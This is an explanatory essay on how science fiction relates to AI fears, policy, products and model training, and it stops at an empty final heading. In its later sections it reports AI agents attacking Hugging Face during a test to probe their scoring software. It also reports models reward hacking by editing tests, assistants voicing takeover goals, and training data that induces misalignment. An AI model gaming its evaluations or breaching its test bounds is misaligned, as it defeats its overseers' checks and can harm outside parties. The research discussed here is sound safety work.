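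Both sides accept that intelligence doesn't give a machine a motive. Zador and LeCun conclude that a machine won't want to dominate unless someone gives it that desire, while Russell concludes that an ordinary goal could be enough to lead it to dominate. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can keep a machine's goals in line with their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, but that Russell might not be if the remaining 0.1% could mean the end of humanity.

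### Whether people expect a smarter machine to be kinder

Most people have never read this debate, and psychologists find that they tend to connect intelligence with goodness. Myers and Everett wanted to know what people mean when they call a more intelligent AI more moral. People might mean only that the AI understands moral rules better, which would be reasonable, or they might also expect it to care more about following them.

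Myers and Everett therefore asked separate questions about moral understanding and moral motivation. In one study, 362 British adults read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. The instructions defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals were. Participants then read that a breakthrough had made OmegaAI or Tom vastly more intelligent. Ratings of moral understanding rose the most, but ratings of concern for fairness, avoiding harm and helping others also rose, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for the AI on a seven-point scale.

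The answers about danger were less consistent. People thought a more intelligent AI would be more dangerous in some of the nine studies and less dangerous in others, with no clear difference in the rest. In the last study, they expected a more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are compatible, because a machine can have better goals and still do more damage when something goes wrong.

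The participants weren't necessarily mistaken. The orthogonality thesis allows intelligence and kindness to go together in practice, and some people may have assumed that OmegaAI's developers would make sure it behaved well, though the description mentioned only a gain in intelligence. The answers may also be out of date, since Myers and Everett collected them in 2023, according to the public record of the data, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*.

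The main studies varied the descriptions of OmegaAI and Tom, not participants' exposure to films, so they can't show that characters like Data taught anyone to expect kindness from intelligent machines. Participants also expected Tom to become more moral when a pill made him more intelligent. They may have learned to associate intelligence with morality by judging other people, and then found Data believable because he fitted that expectation.

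## Does resembling science fiction count against a warning about AI?

Zador and LeCun blamed the fear of a robot takeover on confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate, but they also made an argument about how machines would behave. Other critics only explain the fear. They say people are afraid of advanced AI because they have seen it in films, so nobody needs to take the fear seriously. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how people discuss risks in public, quotes a similar dismissal from the Washington Post, which traced the idea of extinction by AI to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture".

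### A fear that would exist anyway

A debunking argument is meant to undermine a belief by explaining why people hold it, without assuming that the belief is true. In the case of AI, the argument is that stories about rebellious creations are older than computers, and that people who grow up with these stories will fear intelligent machines whether or not the machines are dangerous. If so, their fear is not evidence of danger.

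Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 39°C shows a fever whether or not a child has one, so its reading has a likelihood ratio of 1. The reading gives the child's parents no evidence about whether she is ill, so they have to feel her forehead or find another thermometer.

The debunking argument is a good reply to anyone who says AI must be dangerous because so many people fear it. It also somewhat weakens appeals to experts. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement includes no reasons, so readers have to rely on the signatories' judgement, which films may also have influenced. But the signatories know much more about AI than most people do. Their signatures are evidence to the extent that they would have refused to sign if their research had given them reason to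 disagree.

It is far from clear that films make people afraid regardless of the facts. Brewer and colleagues found no clear overall link between watching science fiction and opposing AI. Their survey could have missed an influence that also reaches people who never watch the films, but that possibility is not evidence that the influence is large.

The same reasoning applies to people who aren't afraid. Films may have made a machine takeover sound so silly that sensible people would laugh at the idea even if it were likely. In that case, their laughter is no better evidence than other people's fear.

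### What an idea's origin can tell us

The genetic fallacy is judging whether a claim is true by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but chemists could test this one against how benzene behaved in the laboratory. Anyone who rejected the structure because it came from a daydream would have committed the genetic fallacy.

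A debunking argument can show that someone's fear is not evidence, but it is a fallacy to conclude from this that there is nothing to fear. Parents would make the same mistake if they found that their thermometer was stuck and sent their child to school without checking her another way.

A claim's origin matters most when we have to take someone's word for it. A jury should be suspicious of a witness who was paid to testify, but the payment matters much less if the witness produces bank records that the jury can check. Readers can likewise check an argument with stated premises. Stuart Russell's robot is more likely to fetch the coffee if nobody can switch it off, and this would still follow if he had got the idea from HAL. To answer him, a critic has to find a false premise or a bad step, as Zador tried to do when he pointed out that attacking people is risky.

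Films can still affect how convincing a premise seems. "Anything that clever would want to be free" may feel obvious to someone who has seen a dozen films about robots escaping, but that feeling shouldn't count for much. Films may also affect which arguments people look for. If thousands of clever people spend decades looking for reasons to fear intelligent machines, they will probably find some that sound good even if the machines are safe. The number of plausible arguments for a popular fear is therefore weak evidence that the fear is justified. Each argument still has to be checked, because some may be sound.

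### What stories did in three early warnings

Three well-known early writers on machines escaping human control mentioned fiction. A reader can test their arguments by removing the stories and seeing what reasoning remains.

Alan Turing, who helped found computer science, gave a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He thought that once machines could think, they would soon overtake "our feeble powers", since they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Samuel Butler described in *Erewhon*. Butler's 1872 novel includes a satirical treatise on machines as an evolving species that might come to rule people.

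Turing gave his reasons before he mentioned Butler, so the novel mainly labels his conclusion. But his argument has a gap at this point. He gives no reason in this passage to expect that machines that think better than we do would want control or be able to take it. A listener who remembered *Erewhon* might not have noticed the gap.

In a BBC broadcast the same year, Turing raised a similar worry without mentioning Butler. He said that even if we could keep thinking machines under control, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to the possibility of the pig or the rat overtaking us, but thought the danger from machines was much closer.

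Scholars disagree about how serious Turing was. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, described the predictions in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff". Others think Turing was mocking intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs. He could have been joking about the intellectuals and serious about the machines. Whatever he intended, the predictions could still be true even if they sound like a comic strip.

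Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, also referred to Butler. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he complained that many people dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed that only what people had put into a machine could come out of it.

Wiener gave his own reasons for concern rather than asking readers to trust Butler. He pointed out that the machines of Butler's day had only power, while newer ones had some ability to think and communicate. His evidence was a type of program that learned to play checkers (draughts) and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He also argued that a machine could act so quickly that people wouldn't understand what it was doing until it was too late to stop it.

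Later in the article, Wiener discusses two stories that he saw as tales about magic that follows instructions literally. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water, can't stop it and nearly drowns. In W.W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from his son's employer after factory machinery kills the son.

He also gave examples without magic. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output might go bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles nobody wants. This illustrates the same problem as the broom, but someone could actually build such a factory. A machine that learned from war games to control real weapons might win by the games' scoring and destroy the country it was supposed to defend.

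Wiener's general claim is that if we can't interfere with a machine once we have started it, we need to be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want. This claim doesn't depend on the fables he cites. One of them doesn't even fit it, because the genie whom a fisherman frees in the *Arabian Nights* has vowed to kill him out of malice, not because he takes a request too literally.

I.J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, first made his argument without telling a story. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one. He expected this to cause an "explosion" of progress that might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

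In a later and more famous version, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

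Good credited science fiction with raising a neglected possibility, but argued for it separately. He also mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. The story raises a possible objection, which is that a machine able to build its successor might not want to.

Another objection is that each improvement may be harder to make than the last. If every new machine is 10% better than the one before, the fiftieth improvement produces a machine about 117 times as good as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Good's argument depends heavily on which of these is closer to the truth, and it is unaffected by novelists having had the same idea.

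### Do dramatic warnings distract people from present harms?

A warning can be accurate and still take attention away from something more urgent. Isabella Hermann, who studies science fiction and politics, argues that taking fictional AI literally distracts people from real problems such as surveillance and discrimination. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An arts and humanities expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make catastrophe easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

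Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: threats to humanity's existence, immediate harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the topic would differ between groups but the writing style would not.

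Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely that outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no such result for that experiment.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
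| Capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read about extinction took it more seriously, but they generally didn't take present harms less seriously. Of the results in the table, only +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The +0.18 result means that people who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

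The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. It didn't reappear in the third experiment. Judging from the published p-value, the third result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale. A small distracting effect is still possible, but a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

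When Hoes announced the results, she called the existential threats "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to the label but accepts the finding, because any bias the label reveals would have pushed her towards the opposite result. Participants read news-style text rather than fiction, so the label also doesn't describe what they read. A two-hour film or years of similar headlines might have a different effect.

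A bigger limitation is that ratings don't force people to choose between risks. Someone who gives extinction an eight out of ten can still give biased decisions a nine, but a government can't spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

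Critics who worry that warnings about extinction divert budgets and legislation from AI's present harms may be right, but they need evidence. Researchers could compare research grants or parliamentary questions about biased decisions before and after a surge in coverage of extinction. They might find that present harms received less money or attention, or that public alarm gave politicians a reason to deal with both.

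### Is the news to blame?

Another common complaint is that journalists spread the fear. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, many computer scientists privately agree that coverage is unfair, and several call it relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots".

Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested the complaint that news about AI is negative. They used Google software that scores the emotional tone of text to analyse AI news from 1956 to 2018, and the results didn't support the complaint. They use "Terminator Syndrome" to mean the unchecked belief that negative news, and images from *The Terminator* in particular, are to blame for public concern about AI. They worry that scientists who believe this will give up on talking to journalists and the public.

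This is good evidence against the claim that most coverage was hostile. It is weaker evidence about the influence of *The Terminator*, because software that scores words will miss a photograph of a metal skeleton above a favourable article. Frightening images and favourable coverage can easily occur together. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware study of three newspapers and a cable news network, found that most coverage was positive, even though Frankenstein-style stories about runaway science were one of the two most common types.

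More recent findings are less favourable. *The guarded engagement loop* describes a large study of headlines from around the world, in which most were neutral but more were negative than positive. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 30 years of the *New York Times*, found that worries about losing control of AI had grown in recent years, as had hopes for AI in healthcare and education. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 headlines and argue that alarmist language in the news contributes to negative views of AI. But headlines only show what editors published, so researchers have to study readers, as Hoes and Gilardi did, to find out whether the headlines frightened anyone.

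A negative headline isn't necessarily biased, because an accurate report of harm done by an AI system will be negative. Judging whether the news is too frightening therefore requires looking at what AI systems have been doing as well as the tone of the coverage.

### When the evidence isn't a story

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly motivated by finding out how their test's scoring software worked. The report is a very different kind of evidence from *The Terminator*, because METR would have had no attack to investigate if the agents had stayed within their test.

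A debunking argument therefore has much less force against someone whose concern rests on this incident. Films may have made her more ready to notice the report, or to believe the worst about it, but they didn't cause the attack. A critic can still ask whether METR is right about the motive, or whether we can learn much from the incident about other AI systems, but answering those questions takes evidence, and pointing out that the story sounds familiar doesn't answer them.

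By METR's account, Hugging Face was a place to look for clues about a test. That apparent motive is closer to Wiener's war machine, which wins on points but sacrifices what its makers wanted, and to instrumental convergence, since information about the scorer was useful for getting a good score. It doesn't fit a revolt like that of Skynet or Čapek's robots. It is also evidence against the idea that AI agents will stay within bounds unless someone gives them a wish to dominate.

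The incident is much weaker evidence that AI will take control from people. Breaking into one company during a test falls far short of overpowering humanity, and a single incident can't show how often agents behave like this. News reports can't show it either, because they rarely cover agents that follow instructions. Estimating a rate would require counting the uneventful tests too.

People who know the films may still picture a revolt when they read that hundreds of AI agents attacked a company together, and so may look for the wrong warning signs. A developer who expected rebellion would watch for hostility towards people, but agents trying only to raise their score may show none. She would learn more by checking what the test rewards and what the agents will do to score well.

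## Have stories influenced the people who build and govern AI?

Very few people decide how a chatbot should talk or what an AI law should say. They have seen the same films as everyone else, and a story that barely changes public opinion could still matter a great deal if it influenced one of them. Historians have to judge whether it did, because no experiment can test what would have happened if, for example, *WarGames* had not come out in 1983.

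The best evidence that a story influenced a decision is a document from the time that links the two. Participants' later recollections are weaker evidence, since people misremember and embellish. A resemblance between a film and a later product or law is much weaker evidence, because both may draw on the same older idea, and screenwriters often get their ideas from engineers. Even a document from the time can mislead, since a law that mentions *Frankenstein* might have been the same without the book.

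### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on the weekend of its release, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*.

The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what happened next in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. On 8 June 1983 Reagan was meeting cabinet members and congressmen at the White House when he put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot. According to MEL Magazine's retelling of Kaplan's account, the defence experts in the room suppressed smirks. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week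 later Reagan was told, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

An article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) links this exchange to NSDD-145, a classified 1984 directive on protecting the government's telecommunications and computers. Vessey gave Reagan's question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), who became the main author of the directive. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) calls the directive the first White House policy directive on hacking.

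Few stories about films and policy are this detailed. This one has a date and named people, and the man who answered the president's question went on to write the directive. But nearly all the accounts come from Kaplan, who published his more than 30 years after the meeting. New America and the Modern War Institute at West Point repeat the story without independently confirming it. A 1983 memo assigning the question to Latham would be better evidence.

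Some experts already knew about the danger. Kaplan told MIT Technology Review (2016) that the history of cyber war "actually begins with the dawn of the Internet". He also reports that the film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had warned about such break-ins in the 1960s. Reagan was in effect hearing an expert's warning through the film.

If Kaplan is right, *WarGames* probably changed when the White House took up the problem, and perhaps whether it did so at all in those years. The film had much less influence on the contents of the directive, which put the NSA in charge of securing the nation's computers, including those of businesses and private citizens. Nothing in the plot suggests that arrangement, though it may have appealed to Latham, a former NSA analyst. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, objected to giving this role to an agency that the law barred from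 spying on Americans, and Congress passed his bill to override the directive.

This also wasn't AI policy. *WarGames* is partly about AI, a military computer that learns from experience and can't tell a game from a war, but Reagan asked about the teenager who broke into it.

### Biden and the Entity

President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David before signing an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, according to *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with him. "If he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI," Reed said, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". The order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government,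 among other things. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Reed was there, so his account is good evidence that Biden saw the film and some evidence that it worried him. It is poor evidence that the film led to the order, because Reed's wording leaves open the possibility that Biden was already concerned. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, then gave the same quotation from Reed.

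Boak and O'Brien give many other causes. Biden's cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his science advisers. He had also seen fake pictures of himself and his dog. In June, the month before the film opened, he met civil society advocates in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed.

The order also shows that a resemblance between a film and a policy is weak evidence of influence. In the film the Entity imitates a colleague's voice to send the hero the wrong way, and the White House that issued the order was worried about faked voices, so the film could be mistaken for the source of that worry. By Reed's account, though, Biden had heard real voice cloning, which needed only three seconds of someone's speech, and he was thinking of older people who might get a call from a scammer who sounded like a relative. The film probably gave him one more example of a danger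 his staff were already working on.

### Frankenstein in a parliamentary resolution

In the first recital of its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament observes that people have long fantasised about building intelligent machines, and lists Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robot of Karel Čapek. Members adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a comment for technology lawyers, joked that one couldn't be sure whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislator.

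The resolution owes very little to *Frankenstein*. It asked the European Commission to propose a law, and much of it is about who should pay when a robot injures somebody. It points out that a 1985 directive on defective products covers only manufacturing defects, which wouldn't be enough for robots that learn for themselves, and it suggests compulsory insurance like that for drivers. Its most notorious suggestion was that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons" who must make good any damage they cause. This was listed as an option alongside compensation funds and compulsory insurance, and the law has long treated companies as persons, so the idea is less like science fiction than it sounds. Čapek's robots and Victor Frankenstein's creature wouldn't qualify as smart robots under the resolution, because its definition requires the "absence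 of life in the biological sense".

Asimov's Laws come closer to affecting the content. Another recital states that they must apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, since nobody can convert them into machine code, and a footnote prints all four, including the Zeroth. But the resolution would contain the same duties without Asimov. It states separately that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot, and it bases its code of conduct for engineers on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, the standard principles of medical ethics.

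Kanta Dihal told the University of Cambridge that the Laws had also appeared in a 100-page report by the US Navy, which she found "slightly terrifying". How worrying this is depends on whether the report relied on the Laws or explained why nobody should.

### A machine that always works

Engineers can take more than quotations from a film. Kirby (2010), in *The Future Is Now*, argues that a film can act as a prototype for a technology that doesn't exist yet. He calls this a "diegetic prototype", from "diegesis", film scholars' term for the world inside a story. A real prototype is expensive and may break down in front of investors, but a fictional one works because the script requires it to, and the characters use it as if it were ordinary. This leaves the audience feeling that the technology is possible, useful and safe. In a later talk, Kirby described such scenes as "pre-product placements",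 because viewers can get the product only by supporting its development.

His best example is the computer in Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* (2002), which Tom Cruise's character controls by moving his hands in the air. While touring the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the film's designers met John Underkoffler, who had just finished a PhD on interactive technology, and hired him as science consultant. He treated the job as research and development. He worked out a complete language of gestures, drawing on sign language and air traffic control signals among other things, and made training videos for the actors.

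Underkoffler even suggested a flaw in the interface. When another character holds out a hand, Cruise's character reaches to shake it and accidentally sweeps all his data into a corner of the screen. The mistake made the machine more believable and showed off its sensitivity.

After the film came out, companies asked Underkoffler whether the technology was real and whether they could pay him to build it. He raised enough money to start a company, Oblong Industries, which then won a development contract from the defence manufacturer Raytheon. Here a film probably did change what people paid for. Much of this account comes from Underkoffler, who had an interest in it, but the company and the contract were real. He was already working on such interfaces when the film's designers found him, so the film didn't give him the idea.

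In an older case, Fritz Lang and his production company paid the rocket scientist Hermann Oberth to build a real rocket, which they planned to launch as a stunt at the premiere of their film *Woman in the Moon* (1929). Until then, Oberth had only theoretical work to show investors, and he needed money for experiments.

Kirby chose his cases to show how these prototypes work, so we can't use them to estimate how often prototypes succeed. The cases do suggest that a frightening plot needn't put investors off. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) is a horror film in which a man uses virtual reality to try to take over the world's computers. Its horror scenes angered some virtual reality enthusiasts, but its success helped the director raise money to develop interactive entertainment. A film that warns against AI might likewise help people raise money to develop it.

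### *Her* and the voice of ChatGPT

In September 2023, Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about his favourite film featuring AI. Film Stories reports that Altman called the idea of a conversational interface in *Her* "incredibly prophetic" and said it had "more than a little bit inspired us". No one from OpenAI could have planted the film's talking operating system, because the company didn't exist in 2013, but Altman talked about the film much as one of Kirby's investors might.

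That is a first-hand statement from the person in charge, but it is vague about what the film inspired. Apple had put its talking assistant, Siri, on phones in 2011, two years before *Her* came out. A company whose software writes fluent replies also has an obvious reason to let people speak to it. OpenAI would very likely have built a voice assistant even without the film.

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a new model, with a voice called Sky, and Altman posted the single word "her". Many listeners thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who plays Samantha in the film *Her*. Johansson said that Altman had asked her to voice the system and that she had declined. According to Fortune (2024), she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at the likeness, and took Altman's post as a hint that it was deliberate.

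Altman replied that the voice belonged to another actress and "was never intended to resemble hers". OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | The casting agency calls for voice actors and gets over 400 submissions within a week |
| June and July 2023 | The five chosen actors, including Sky's, record in San Francisco |
| 11 September 2023 | Altman asks Johansson to be a sixth voice, and she declines a week later |
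| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI launches the five voices |
| 10 May 2024 | Altman contacts Johansson's team again |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI introduces GPT-4o |
| 19 May 2024 | OpenAI pauses the use of Sky |

OpenAI was defending itself when it published this, but other evidence supports the main point. The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, draws on documents, recordings, casting directors and the agent of the actress who voiced Sky. The casting flier asked for a "warm, engaging" and charismatic voice and didn't ask for a Johansson imitation. The agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. In brief recordings the Post heard, the actress's natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

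This is strong evidence against the claim that OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice or hired an impersonator after she refused. It can't show what the people choosing the actors had in mind when they thought a voice sounded right. Altman was travelling for much of the casting and, according to the OpenAI manager who ran the project, wasn't closely involved.

*Her* probably did influence Altman's decision to approach Johansson, as well as how he presented the product. OpenAI already had five voices when he first approached her, and he asked again three days before the demonstration. By her account, he said that her voice would comfort people. He could have said that about many actors, but he chose the one who had played an AI in *Her*, a film he praised in public the same month and whose title he later posted.

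OpenAI hired a film director to help develop ChatGPT's personality, and together they planned how it should respond to a user who asks it to be his girlfriend. They settled on the answer "consider me a cheerleader not a participant". This departs from the love story in *Her*, where Samantha falls in love when asked much the same thing.

### What the heads of AI companies say about fiction

Altman is not the only AI leader who admires *Her*. It came top when Fortune (2023) asked AI leaders for their favourite films about AI. Luis Ceze, who ran the company OctoML, praised how naturally it portrays conversation with a machine, "which in many ways generative AI is realizing today". The journalist Karen Hao, whom Film Stories also quotes, thinks that artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI that OpenAI aims to build, has no agreed definition, so its builders use popular culture to give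 it a shape. If she is right, films help engineers picture what they are trying to make, as well as helping companies sell it.

Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels come up as often as any film. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called them formative. Language Log's *The future of AI* reports that Elon Musk told an audience in 2024 that AI would probably bring about Banks's "space socialism". Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has named its landing ships after spacecraft in the novels, a clear example of a story supplying only the words.

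Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, draws on fiction but is wary of it. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* takes its title from a 1960s poem by Richard Brautigan. North (2025) is unsure whether the title is lightly ironic or reveals Amodei's "deep dreaminess". In the essay, Amodei says he wants to avoid "sci-fi" baggage because it makes people take claims about the future less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable. He still ends with the *Culture* novels, calling the Culture's values "a winning strategy" (quoted in *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right*, a 2024 MetaFilter post).

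In *The Player of Games*, the novel Amodei has in mind, a man from the Culture beats the emperor of a brutal state at the game that its whole political system is based on. Banks decided who would win, so the match is no evidence that decent values prevail. Amodei also gives a separate reason to think they do, which is that such values come from many small decisions with clear moral force and tend to bring people together. That reason may be too hopeful, but it doesn't rely on the novel.

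Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilisation. She would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei writes that he keeps thinking about the scene. But he also complains that some of the loudest people warning about AI in 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. Separately, he worries about what AI models themselves pick up from stories of machine rebellion.

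A scene that someone keeps thinking about may affect his judgement, or he may remember it because it fits what he already believed. We can't tell from Amodei's essay which is true of him, and he may not know himself. None of these executives has said that a novel led him to run a safety test or cancel a product. Their statements are good evidence of what they like and how they explain their work to outsiders. Altman's calls to Johansson are better evidence of influence, because they are hard to explain without the film.

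### Counting films and scientists

Beth Singler, one of the Cambridge researchers, says that young white men write most stories about AI for people like themselves, and that this "directly influences AI researchers and the research they do". Her claim could well be right, but it was still a hypothesis when the University of Cambridge published it, because the project was still studying what AI researchers read and whether it affected their work.

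In *Who makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal and two colleagues examined 142 influential films from 1920 to 2020 that feature AI, and found that only about 8% of the AI scientists in them were women. Women are also a minority of real AI professionals, but most estimates put their share well above 8%.

They suggest that such films may discourage women from working in AI and make it easier for employers to overlook them. The count can't show this, because writers may have exaggerated what they saw in real laboratories, and something other than films, such as a computing class, may put girls off. Researchers could randomly assign teenagers to watch films with male or female AI scientists and ask about their career plans. A better test would follow them until they chose a degree, since interest in a career a week after a film may not lead to a job.

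Mateo Sanguino (2026), in *The Pygmalion effect in AI*, looks for influence on a larger scale by comparing research papers, films and policies over time, partly with a Granger causality test. Despite its name, the test shows only whether the past of one series helps to predict another better than that second series' own past does. Christmas card sales, for example, rise before Christmas every year and predict it without causing it. Similarly, a breakthrough in computing might inspire a film within two years and many papers within four, which would make the film seem to have influenced the research.

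Mateo Sanguino reports a strong interaction between research and films, with policy growing more slowly. Films may help to drive AI development, as he believes, but this pattern could also arise if film-makers and scientists were responding to the same machines. Distinguishing between these explanations would require tracing individual decisions, as Kaplan did when he followed Reagan's question from Vessey to Latham.

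## Do stories about AI change how AI systems behave?

Stories about AI can also reach AI systems directly, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, including science fiction, film reviews and essays about dangerous machines. A model could learn bad behaviour from these stories although they are invented. *The Terminator*, for example, could make a chatbot slightly more likely to misbehave even if the film is no evidence that machines will revolt.

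### How a model learns what an AI would do

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, developers give the model a passage and adjust it so that the actual next word becomes slightly more probable. They repeat this an enormous number of times. In many stories that begin with a computer learning that its owner plans to switch it off, the computer resists, because the conflict gives the writer a plot. A model that predicts these stories well has to give resistance a high probability, and it can do this without wanting anything.

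In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model on examples of good conversations and reward it for good answers. This teaches it to answer as one character, or persona, usually a helpful assistant, though it can still write as a pirate or a murderer if asked. Post-training can't cover every situation, so the assistant may fall back on what pretraining taught it about how an AI behaves when it meets an unfamiliar one.

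In February 2026, three Anthropic researchers set out a version of this account, which they called the persona selection model. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critical post on LessWrong, quotes their remark that many fictional AIs "are bad role models", with the Terminator and HAL as examples. The researchers also wrote that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make more paperclips. Chatbots aren't rewarded for making paperclips, so the idea almost certainly came from text. But the paperclip maximiser comes from philosophers' arguments about AI, so the example shows the influence of writing about AI in general, not of fiction in particular.

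Fiction does affect models in other ways. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) describes an experiment in which including fiction in the training text of BERT, an early language model, significantly affected how it produced characters. This result does not show whether fiction makes an assistant behave worse.

### How the hypothesis developed

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training models on text about badly behaved AI makes them behave badly. Some early evidence came from Anthropic's January 2025 research on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model asked to write a working program might edit the tests that the program is supposed to pass. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward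 hack but didn't demonstrate it. This training could increase or decrease a model's reward hacking.

In March 2025 Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, published *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He argued that training a model to predict a blog post about how powerful AI will probably have bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to build a dataset to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies on a small scale, and then a large company to try them on a large scale, with each step depending on good results from the one before. He told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

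Later that year, another group at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to reward hack also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the group could prevent this by training the model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. So what a model has learned about the meaning of an action can affect how it behaves afterwards. None of this research separated fiction from other kinds of text.

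### Training models on different text about AI

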